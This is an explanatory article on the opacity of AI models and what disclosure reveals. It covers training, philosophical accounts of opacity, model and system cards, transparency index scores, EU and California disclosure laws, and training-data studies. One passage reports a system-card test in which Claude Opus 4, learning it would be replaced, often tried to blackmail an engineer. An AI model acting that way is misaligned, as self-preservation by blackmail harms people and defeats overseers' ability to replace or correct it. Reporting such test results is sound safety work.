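# Transparency of AI black-box models: what disclosure can reveal about model behaviour and what it cannot

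## What does it mean to call an AI model a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot see why it turns one into the other. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), a philosophical study of machine learning in astronomy, uses the term this way. Engineers used it long before machine learning, for any device they studied only through its inputs and outputs. Today it most often refers to large neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots.

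A common remedy is disclosure, in which the developer gives outsiders information about the model, such as documents, training data, code or the numbers inside the model. How much this helps depends on what outsiders lack and what they want to do with the information. If the model is a simple formula that a company has kept secret, publishing the formula is enough to show outsiders how it works, but someone who has every number in a large network may still have no idea why the model refused a particular request.

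### How developers make a network

A neural network is a very long formula, calculated in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new numbers to the next layer. In a language model, the input numbers stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output numbers are probabilities, one for each token that could come next. To produce a chatbot's reply, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again, repeating this many times.

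The weights start out random, and the output is gibberish. The first stage of training, pretraining, changes that. The developer collects a large body of text, and a program works through it, comparing the model's probabilities at each point with the token that actually follows. From this it calculates a loss, a number that is low when the model gave the right token a high probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of about 0.7. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

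new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

It repeats this an enormous number of times. The resulting model continues text well but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

Post-training is the further training that shapes the model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with fine-tuning, which here means training on a smaller set of examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and the program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

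People choose the data, the layout of the network, the loss, the reward and the step size used to train a model, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers. If a conventional program refuses refunds after thirty days, a programmer wrote a line that makes it do so, and a colleague can find that line. A language model may also refuse refunds after thirty days without containing any such line. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* separates two algorithms that are easy to confuse. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights, which people wrote and understand. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the adjusted weights carry out, and knowing the learning algorithm does not reveal it.

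### A network small enough to read

The gap between seeing the numbers and knowing the rule exists even in a tiny network. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and compute:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. This rule isn't written anywhere in the network, which consists of a few 1s, a −1 and a −2. The reader has to work it out, either by running all four cases and spotting the pattern or by reasoning about the parts: h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 is above zero only when both are on, and subtracting h2 twice cancels the count of two.

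A different network, with g1 = max(0, x1 − x2), g2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and y = g1 + g2, gives the same four answers, so someone who tested only those four cases could not tell the two networks apart. But when both inputs are 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The first computes a function of the sum of the inputs, and the second computes the distance between them. "Exactly one input is on" is a fair summary of either network only when every input is 0 or 1.

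With two inputs, all this takes a few minutes. A model with 7 billion weights is small by current standards, yet a person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 222 years to read them all. As in the small example, reading the weights would be easier than working out what they do together. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and it is unclear how anyone would find turbulence or temperature in it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such higher-level descriptions from the weights of large networks.

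### Secrecy, skill and scale

People call systems opaque for quite different reasons. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separated three of them, with spam filters, credit scoring and search engines among her cases:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state deliberately keeps the workings to itself.
- **Lack of technical skill.** The information is there, but the person looking at it cannot read code or follow the mathematics.
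- **The scale and character of machine learning.** The procedure that training produces, with its very many interacting quantities, does not match the way people reason, whatever their expertise.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, said that the debate had often conflated the three, and its author admitted doing so himself.

Disclosure can make a model understandable when secrecy is what makes it a black box. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on Rudin's 2019 work, give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that the method is simple enough for people to follow, but COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary. Publishing the method would therefore make it understandable, at least to a reader who knows some statistics.

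Lack of skill is a harder problem for disclosure to solve, because much depends on whom the developer writes for. Source code alone doesn't help a defendant who cannot read it, but a plain-language document might, and so might an expert who reads the code for them.

Publication alone does little to reduce the opacity that comes from a model's scale. Páez (2025), in *Explainability of Algorithms*, points out that the inner workings of large neural networks are inaccessible even to the people who design them. A developer can disclose the data, code, weights and test results, but it has no readable statement of the learned algorithm, and no legal duty to publish could produce one. A commercial chatbot is typically opaque to its users for all of Burrell's reasons at once, so a developer that sincerely promises "full transparency" can end the secrecy without making the chatbot much easier to understand.

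### Opaque to whom?

The most cited definition of opacity comes from Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's own nature makes it impossible for X to know all those elements. Nearly everything is opaque to somebody by the weaker definition. For example, most people do not know how a printer binds a book, though they could find out. Humphreys applied the more serious, essential form to simulations because, he argued, they involve so many computations that no person or group could examine and justify each one. He later extended his account to deep neural networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes his "representational opacity" as covering both the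 content of the model that training builds and the way training builds it.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, questions the phrase "epistemically relevant element", on which the definition depends. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at each date, there are few enough for a scientist to know something about them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Similarly, a reader who checks every sum in the tiny network above knows all its small elements, but may still not have noticed that the output signals when exactly one input is on. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits trained networks better, because it includes understanding and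 allows for degrees of opacity. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also defends treating opacity as a matter of degree.

Philosophers disagree about whether opacity lies in the observer or in the system. Humphreys defines it by what an agent can know. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, defends that reading even for essential opacity, which occurs when a given agent cannot realistically overcome its real-world constraints. Such opacity depends on the agent's situation as much as on the machine. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from an agent's limits nor changes with them. A plausible example is a system with no shortcut to its results, since even a cleverer observer would have to wait for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer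 Simulations in Science* (2013) reports Bedau's view that the only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to let them run.

*Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes the opacity of simulations to developers neglecting good software engineering. That may be true of a climate model built up through decades of patches, but it applies poorly to a trained network, because no programmer wrote the weights and tidier programming would not make them readable.

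However the metaphysical dispute is resolved, it is more useful to describe opacity relative to an observer when judging disclosure. Whether a model is transparent can be answered only for a particular observer, because the same model can be opaque to a customer who sees only its replies, somewhat less opaque to an auditor with its test records, and less opaque still to the engineer who trained it.

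### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person would have to know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of the program, including the hardware and input data used.

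Creel's examples show why one kind of transparency cannot replace another. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. An engineer would not find this fault by studying the algorithm or the code, because it occurs only when the program runs. Structural faults, by contrast, are in the code itself. Cosmologists had long relied on two standard software packages, and one team discovered previously unknown coding errors only when it ran the same calculation through both.

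A neural network can be a black box even to someone who has its code and weights. The program that runs a language model can be short, and with the weights and an input, a computer can log every intermediate number. Creel grants that, for smaller networks at least, this amounts to knowing how the algorithm is realised in code. Functional transparency is still missing, because an observer can follow each step that led to a classification without being able to say why the network got it right or how much each part contributed. Humphreys had suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel answers that people can understand a trivial program even though it runs too fast to watch, so speed is not the obstacle. Tracing one path from one input to one output also reveals little about the other paths.

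When a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, the user never sees several of the things that shape a reply. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages), any documents that a search tool fetched, and the random draw that picked each token. A developer that logs these things can disclose them. With those records, people may well be able to explain an odd reply without learning anything about the algorithm in the weights.

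### Explaining and predicting

People want transparency for at least two purposes: to explain why a given behaviour occurred and to predict what the model will do. These purposes call for different evidence.

Prediction and explanation can each succeed without the other. Creel discusses the economist Ray Fair's model of elections, in which a strong economy gets the party in power re-elected. The correlation is fairly robust, so it is somewhat useful for forecasting, but it doesn't explain what connects the economy to the vote. In the telescope example, an engineer who finds the flipped bit has explained the bad reading, but could not have predicted which bit a cosmic ray would hit.

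Suppose a customer-service chatbot promises a refund that the company does not offer. An explanation would name a cause, such as an outdated policy page in the prompt or post-training that rewarded answers that pleased customers. Several explanations will fit any behaviour that has already happened, so each needs a test, such as removing the policy page and rerunning the same conversation many times to see whether the promises stop. A prediction has to be made before the behaviour occurs, and it has to cover messages that no customer has yet sent. Because the chatbot draws tokens at random, the prediction will usually be a rate, such as the number of false promises per thousand conversations, which one can check by counting.

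Running the model on a given input and looking at the result is observation, which differs from both of these and which anybody with enough access can do. A model in use will meet far more inputs than anyone can try beforehand, so every forecast extrapolates from tested cases to untested ones. The two small networks agreed on every on-or-off input but gave different outputs at 0.5. Most of the uncertainty in predicting a model concerns its generalisation, which is how it behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Explanation is also not the only basis for trust. Doboszewski and Elder argue that an opaque method can be reliable where independent methods check its results.

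### Levels of access

What an outsider can attempt depends on what the developer has handed over. Four levels cover most cases.

| Level of access | What the outsider has | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Model cards or the longer system cards, which describe a model's uses, tests and limits; datasheets, which describe a dataset | Read the developer's account of the model |
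| Query access | A way to send inputs and receive outputs | Test inputs of the outsider's own choosing |
| Open weights | The weights and the code to run them, usually without the training data | Run the model privately, record every intermediate number, alter the weights |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code and usually checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Search the data, follow a behaviour through training, retrain with some of the data left out |

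The levels are only roughly ordered. One company may publish two hundred pages about a model that outsiders can only query, while another releases weights with hardly a page of description. Even a fully open release need not include the system prompt that a business adds when it deploys the model, so someone with everything in the bottom row can still lack the facts about a particular run.

Some query interfaces return only text, while others also return the probability the model gave to each token. These probabilities let an outsider distinguish an answer the model gave a 98% probability from one that was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference between interfaces as a design choice, not a technical necessity, and describes the industry as moving towards showing less.

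What users learn through query access can also go out of date. Downloaded weights stay the same, but a company can replace a hosted model overnight under the same name. A researcher who spent a month learning how the model responds may then have to start again. After an update, the same input can produce a different output, and the user cannot tell why. Joshua Hatherley called this problem "update opacity" in 2025, and *Update Opacity* (2026) examines it. Humphreys's definition covers it too, since it makes opacity relative to a time as well as to a person.

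## What do AI developers disclose about their models, and what does the law require?

Most people who use a language model have only the developer's documents to go on. These range from a web page of fewer than 300 words to reports of more than a hundred pages. Some describe only what went into the model, while others report how it did on tests or how the developer wants it to behave. Companies publish much of this voluntarily, but the European Union and California now require some of it.

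### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits. Whoever assembled a dataset answers questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. A datasheet doesn't state how any model behaves, though it may support a guess. If a collection of medical photographs has few pictures of dark skin, a model trained on it will probably do worse on dark skin, but somebody has to test the model to find out.

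Model cards contain claims about behaviour. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as short documents giving a model's intended uses, the data used to test it and the results. They wanted developers to break the results down by group and by condition, because a good average can hide a bad result for some people. One of their sample cards covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A reader can use this result to predict errors in new photographs if they resemble the ones in the test. The card doesn't explain why the program makes more of these mistakes with older men.

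Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, adopted the model card format, but many real cards leave parts of it out. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined ten published cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular at the time. All ten covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. The original format also has a section for factors that make a model more or less accurate, such as the lighting in a photograph. The study found few descriptions of these factors, although users would need this information most to judge whether a good test result applies to their own case.

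A smile detector has one task, so its developer can test it on each group of people. People ask chatbots for almost anything, so no similar breakdown could cover every request. Developers of the largest models therefore publish system cards, which cover many more tests and also describe the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, runs to more than a hundred pages. In one test it describes, Anthropic gave Opus 4 a role in an invented company. Opus 4 read emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail the engineer.

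Some claims in system cards commit the developer to more than others. The blackmail test result describes what the model did in a particular scenario. Other claims are much looser. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statement in OpenAI's system card for o3 that the model "can refuse to invoke the image generation tool" when it detects a prompt that may break OpenAI's policies. This would be true whether the model refused nearly always or hardly ever. For comparison, the index also quotes test scores that IBM published for one of its Granite models, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. Anyone with the same test could check those scores, though they may not hold in everyday use.

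Developers also publish rules for how a model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse. These rules describe what the developer intends. If a rule forbids giving medical advice, a user who gets it anyway can at least tell that something went wrong.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, rates companies on how much they disclose. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each company separately on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time.

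| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new |
| xAI | 14 | new |

The mean score is about 41, and IBM's 95 is the highest in the Index's history. The scores measure how much a company discloses, not how well people understand its model. Some indicators, such as water use and the company's organisation chart, are unrelated to the model's behaviour, and no indicator covers whether anyone can work out the learned algorithm from the weights.

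Training data is one of the topics companies disclose least about. On basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages, they earned an average of 15% of the available points, and eight of the 13 earned none. They did somewhat better on how they acquired the data, at 31%. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Companies disclosed almost as little about compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed it for the final training run.

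Wan and colleagues give some reasons why companies withhold this information. Copyright holders are suing several developers, so a detailed list of sources could become evidence against the company that published it. Companies also regard their data and computing power as a competitive advantage. Google told the researchers that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data by planting harmful material for the model to learn from. But much also depends on what a company chooses to do, since IBM earned all 34 points on resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

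Developers that release a model's weights do not always disclose other information about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let people download the models that the Index assessed, yet all three scored below the mean. Writer, which did not release its model's weights, scored 72.

Companies publish more about tests, but outsiders often cannot judge how reliable the results are. Twelve of the 13 companies released results on what their models can do. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. If the training data contained the test questions, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score is a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. Outsiders cannot rule this out without the data or a measurement of the overlap.

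Fewer companies publish tests of how a model might do harm. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Eight listed the measures they take in post-training to prevent harm, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well those measures work. Customers of the other five do not know how often the safeguards fail.

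Every company keeps a public log of changes to its models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Their customers may therefore struggle to confirm they are still using the version they tested.

Public information about what happens after release is also incomplete. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a review of 13 developers by Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, which drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The group found more public information than ever about how people use the models and about possible effects on jobs. It could not establish how common harms and serious incidents are, which would help in predicting how often a model will go wrong.

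### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Only nine companies appear in both editions, and the four newcomers averaged less than 22 points. Based on the changes in the table, the nine companies' scores fell by an average of five or six points, about a third of the fall in the overall mean. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM's and Writer's scores rose sharply.

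Even those nine companies faced a different set of indicators. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original list, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and only nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for in post-training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

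The way the researchers gathered information also affected the scores. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own reports for the Index, often including facts they had never published. In 2025 Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers searched for public information about them instead. Across all 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25. Part of that gap is probably due to unpublished facts that a search cannot find. Secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report.

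Some companies did withhold things they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that included the categories of risk it had considered, but published no such report for Llama 4. The Mistral model assessed in 2024 had public weights, but the one assessed in 2025 did not. Still, the fall of 17 points is a poor measure of how far the industry as a whole has moved. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the 2025 mean is still four points above the 2023 one. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

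### What the European Union requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models must disclose, and to whom. The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

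The developer must write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and must give it to the authorities on request. It must give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The Act exempts many free and open-source models from the first two duties, but not from the summary.

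Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to publish only the training-data summary. They can give test results, the best evidence of behaviour that the article covers, to the regulator alone. Officials at the EU's AI Office may therefore know a good deal about a model that remains opaque to its users. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, encourages developers to consider publishing more.

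For the first year, the Commission could not penalise a developer that ignored these duties. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to fix problems. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access to the model may be the most useful of these powers for understanding behaviour, because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's account.

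*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summaries. Of the five summaries it graded from other developers, four passed. The best was for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI project, and the one that failed was Microsoft's, for its Phi model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that if small research teams can produce a good summary, well-funded companies can too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, four days before fines became possible, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement had some effect.

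The Commission supplies a template for the summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September 2026, shows how much detail one developer provided. OpenAI ticked the highest of the three ranges for the amount of text, more than 10 trillion tokens. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. It also named three of its own models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources of synthetic data (training examples generated by a model). In the field for the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it listed types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources, but no domain names.

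The form has no field for the reward signal used in reinforcement learning or for the results of safety tests. OpenAI states that the types and quantities of data in the summary apply to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Two releases that behave differently can therefore share one summary, which would not explain the difference.

### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 also concerns training data. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers had to post documentation about their data by 1 January 2026, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The law covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that were released in 2022 or later and are available to Californians. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that it could also cover a company that materially modifies someone else's model, so it may apply well beyond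 the largest laboratories.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists twelve topics that the documentation must cover in a high-level summary. Most concern the data's origin and legal status, including who owned it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information. Others cover the amount and type of data, when it was collected and first used, and any synthetic data. Two topics relate a little more closely to the model's behaviour, since the developer must describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or altered them, but none of the twelve requires test results.

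AB 2013 does not require companies to publish their models' weights or design, or the full contents of their datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. It also has no enforcement provision, so California's attorney general has to rely on the state's general unfair competition law. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might point her to a dataset and a range of dates, but the law doesn't require a searchable list of individual works.

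SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also took effect in January 2026. It deals more directly with model behaviour because it concerns the dangers of the most powerful models. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model. When they release a new model of this size, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, summarise their assessments of those risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office.

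SB 53 treats an incident as "catastrophic" only if, roughly, a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A report under the law might therefore contain evidence on whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but it does not have to cover whether the model flatters its users or invents legal citations.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

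xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* recounts. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, and so take its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. It also argued that the law compels speech, contrary to the First Amendment. It wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over.

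On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but said xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training-data statements, which probably weakened xAI's case.

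The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and a Ninth Circuit panel heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

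The dispute over speech was partly about what training data reveals about a model. Judge Bernal treated the required statements as commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate. He reasoned that facts about the datasets help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. xAI objected that California was targeting training data to influence the opinions its models express, but the judge found no sign of this in the statute. Both arguments depend on a strong link between the data and the output, but neither required showing how much a person can infer about a model from a page describing its data.

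### What OpenAI's California statement reveals about its models

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a useful test of that assumption. It is fewer than 300 words long and covers all of OpenAI's public systems together. OpenAI says it uses public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The datasets contain trillions of tokens of text, images, audio and audiovisual content, some of which may be under copyright or include personal information. The table compares this summary with the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra on some questions a user might have.

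| A user's question | California statement | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is this about? | No particular model | GPT-6 Astra and later releases in its lifecycle |
| How recent is its knowledge? | OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and still does | The latest data is from no later than 6 August 2026 |
| Will it do better in English than in Estonian? | No information | "Strong" English coverage, with no share given for any language |
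| Could it repeat somebody's personal details? | The data may include personal information, though OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Filters reduce personal information, with no figure for what remains |
| Why did it refuse a harmless request? | No information | OpenAI may use synthetic examples for safety training, with no description of what they teach |
| Why did it promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer? | No information | No information |

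The date in the EU summary supports a fairly firm prediction about the September version of GPT-6 Astra. The model cannot have learned the result of an October 2026 football match in training, so it can give the score only by looking it up or guessing. The California statement doesn't support this kind of prediction for any model, because it gives no end date. Both documents support weaker inferences about personal information. If the training data included personal information, the model might repeat it, but a user cannot tell from either document whether this happens once in a thousand conversations or once in a billion.

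OpenAI's statement neither supports nor rules out any explanation for refusals or false promises. If the shop's chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, its false promise could come from post-training, from old refund policies on the web or from the shop's own system prompt. OpenAI says that it processes its datasets with "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, but that would be true whether or not the chatbot had made the promise.

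California asked OpenAI only about data, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of evading a question about behaviour, and the statement refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more. The statement is also of some practical use to users, who learn that OpenAI may train on what they type and that they can opt out. But it gives little detail even about data. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their work, and objects that such statements also leave out why developers chose the data they did.

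The two documents also give different start dates for data collection. In California, OpenAI says that it started collecting data in approximately 2018. In the EU summary, it says that it collected crawled web data from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, a period that starts before the company existed. Perhaps 2013 refers to old pages in an archive and 2018 to when OpenAI began gathering data itself, but a reader has no way to tell. These dates are among the few specific figures in either document.

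## What does knowing the training data tell you about a model?

OpenAI's two summaries give only a rough idea of what its models were trained on. Someone who had the training text could search it for a fact, count how often the fact appears and, with enough computing power, retrain the model without those passages. A few developers publish everything needed to do this, and experiments on their models show how much researchers can learn about a model from its full corpus (the whole body of text used in training).

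### Models with public training data

Outsiders who have only a model's weights cannot reproduce its training or study how the choice of data affected the result, as Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Instella*. Instella, a 3-billion-weight model from the chipmaker AMD, is fully open, so anyone can inspect the 4.07 trillion tokens of general text used in its first stage of pretraining, the 58 billion tokens that followed, which lean towards reasoning and mathematics, and the 2.3 million instruction-response pairs used in fine-tuning.

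The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, publishes its Olmo models in the same way, along with checkpoints. A researcher can load a checkpoint, edit the documents that come next in training and repeat that stretch. Everything else stays the same, so the edit is the cause of any difference in behaviour larger than the normal variation between runs. For *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained an Olmo 2 model with 1.5 billion weights and fitted ten experiments into one run, changing only 1.8% of the data. They also released software for similar experiments on Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. Retraining is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial chatbots.

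### Which facts a model can recall

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, tested how well the contents of a corpus predict which questions a model can answer. They used nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on 97 million public web documents, and 14,180 questions from two standard sets. For each question, they searched the corpus for likely documents, kept those containing the answer, and had another language model discard those that contained its words only by chance. For example, South Carolina is the answer to a question about who won the basketball championship, but a page about a team's loss to South Carolina doesn't say who won it. The corpus contained answers to about two-thirds of the questions in one set and 71% in the other.

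A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights answered about 1% of questions correctly when the answer was not in its training data. When the answer was there, the model got 20% right in one question set and 11% in the other. A fact's absence from the training data is therefore much better evidence that the model will get it wrong than its presence is that the model will get it right.

How often an answer appears in the training data helps predict whether a model will get it right. In the larger models, accuracy more than doubled between answers found in one to five documents and answers found in more than 50. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, got almost nothing right however common the answer was, so predictions based on document counts also need to account for the model's size.

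The wording of a question also affects whether a model answers correctly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with how often a person or thing appears in the training data, and also with how often the particular form of its name appears. A model may therefore answer a question that uses someone's common name but fail when the same question uses a rarer one.

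Comparing two corpora can also show which will produce the model that recalls more facts. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens of mostly public-domain text and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then tested both on 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The two names in a fact appeared together at least ten times for 601 of the facts in the first corpus and 3,221 in Wikipedia. The first model got 3.6% of all the facts right and the Wikipedia model 13.4%, so counting names alone would have predicted which model did better. However, each model recalled only about a fifth of the facts that its corpus supported.

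None of this proves that repetition causes learning, because facts that people often write about may also be easier to guess. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested the cause directly in *Rewriting History*, using two Olmo 2 models. They chose facts that a model had learned between one checkpoint and the next, went back to the earlier checkpoint, changed the documents used between the two and repeated the training five times. When they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that baseline only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

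Documents that state a fact help a model learn it, but other documents help too. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the rest of the effect may come from earlier training batches or from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. A search for sentences saying that Paris is the capital of France would miss both.

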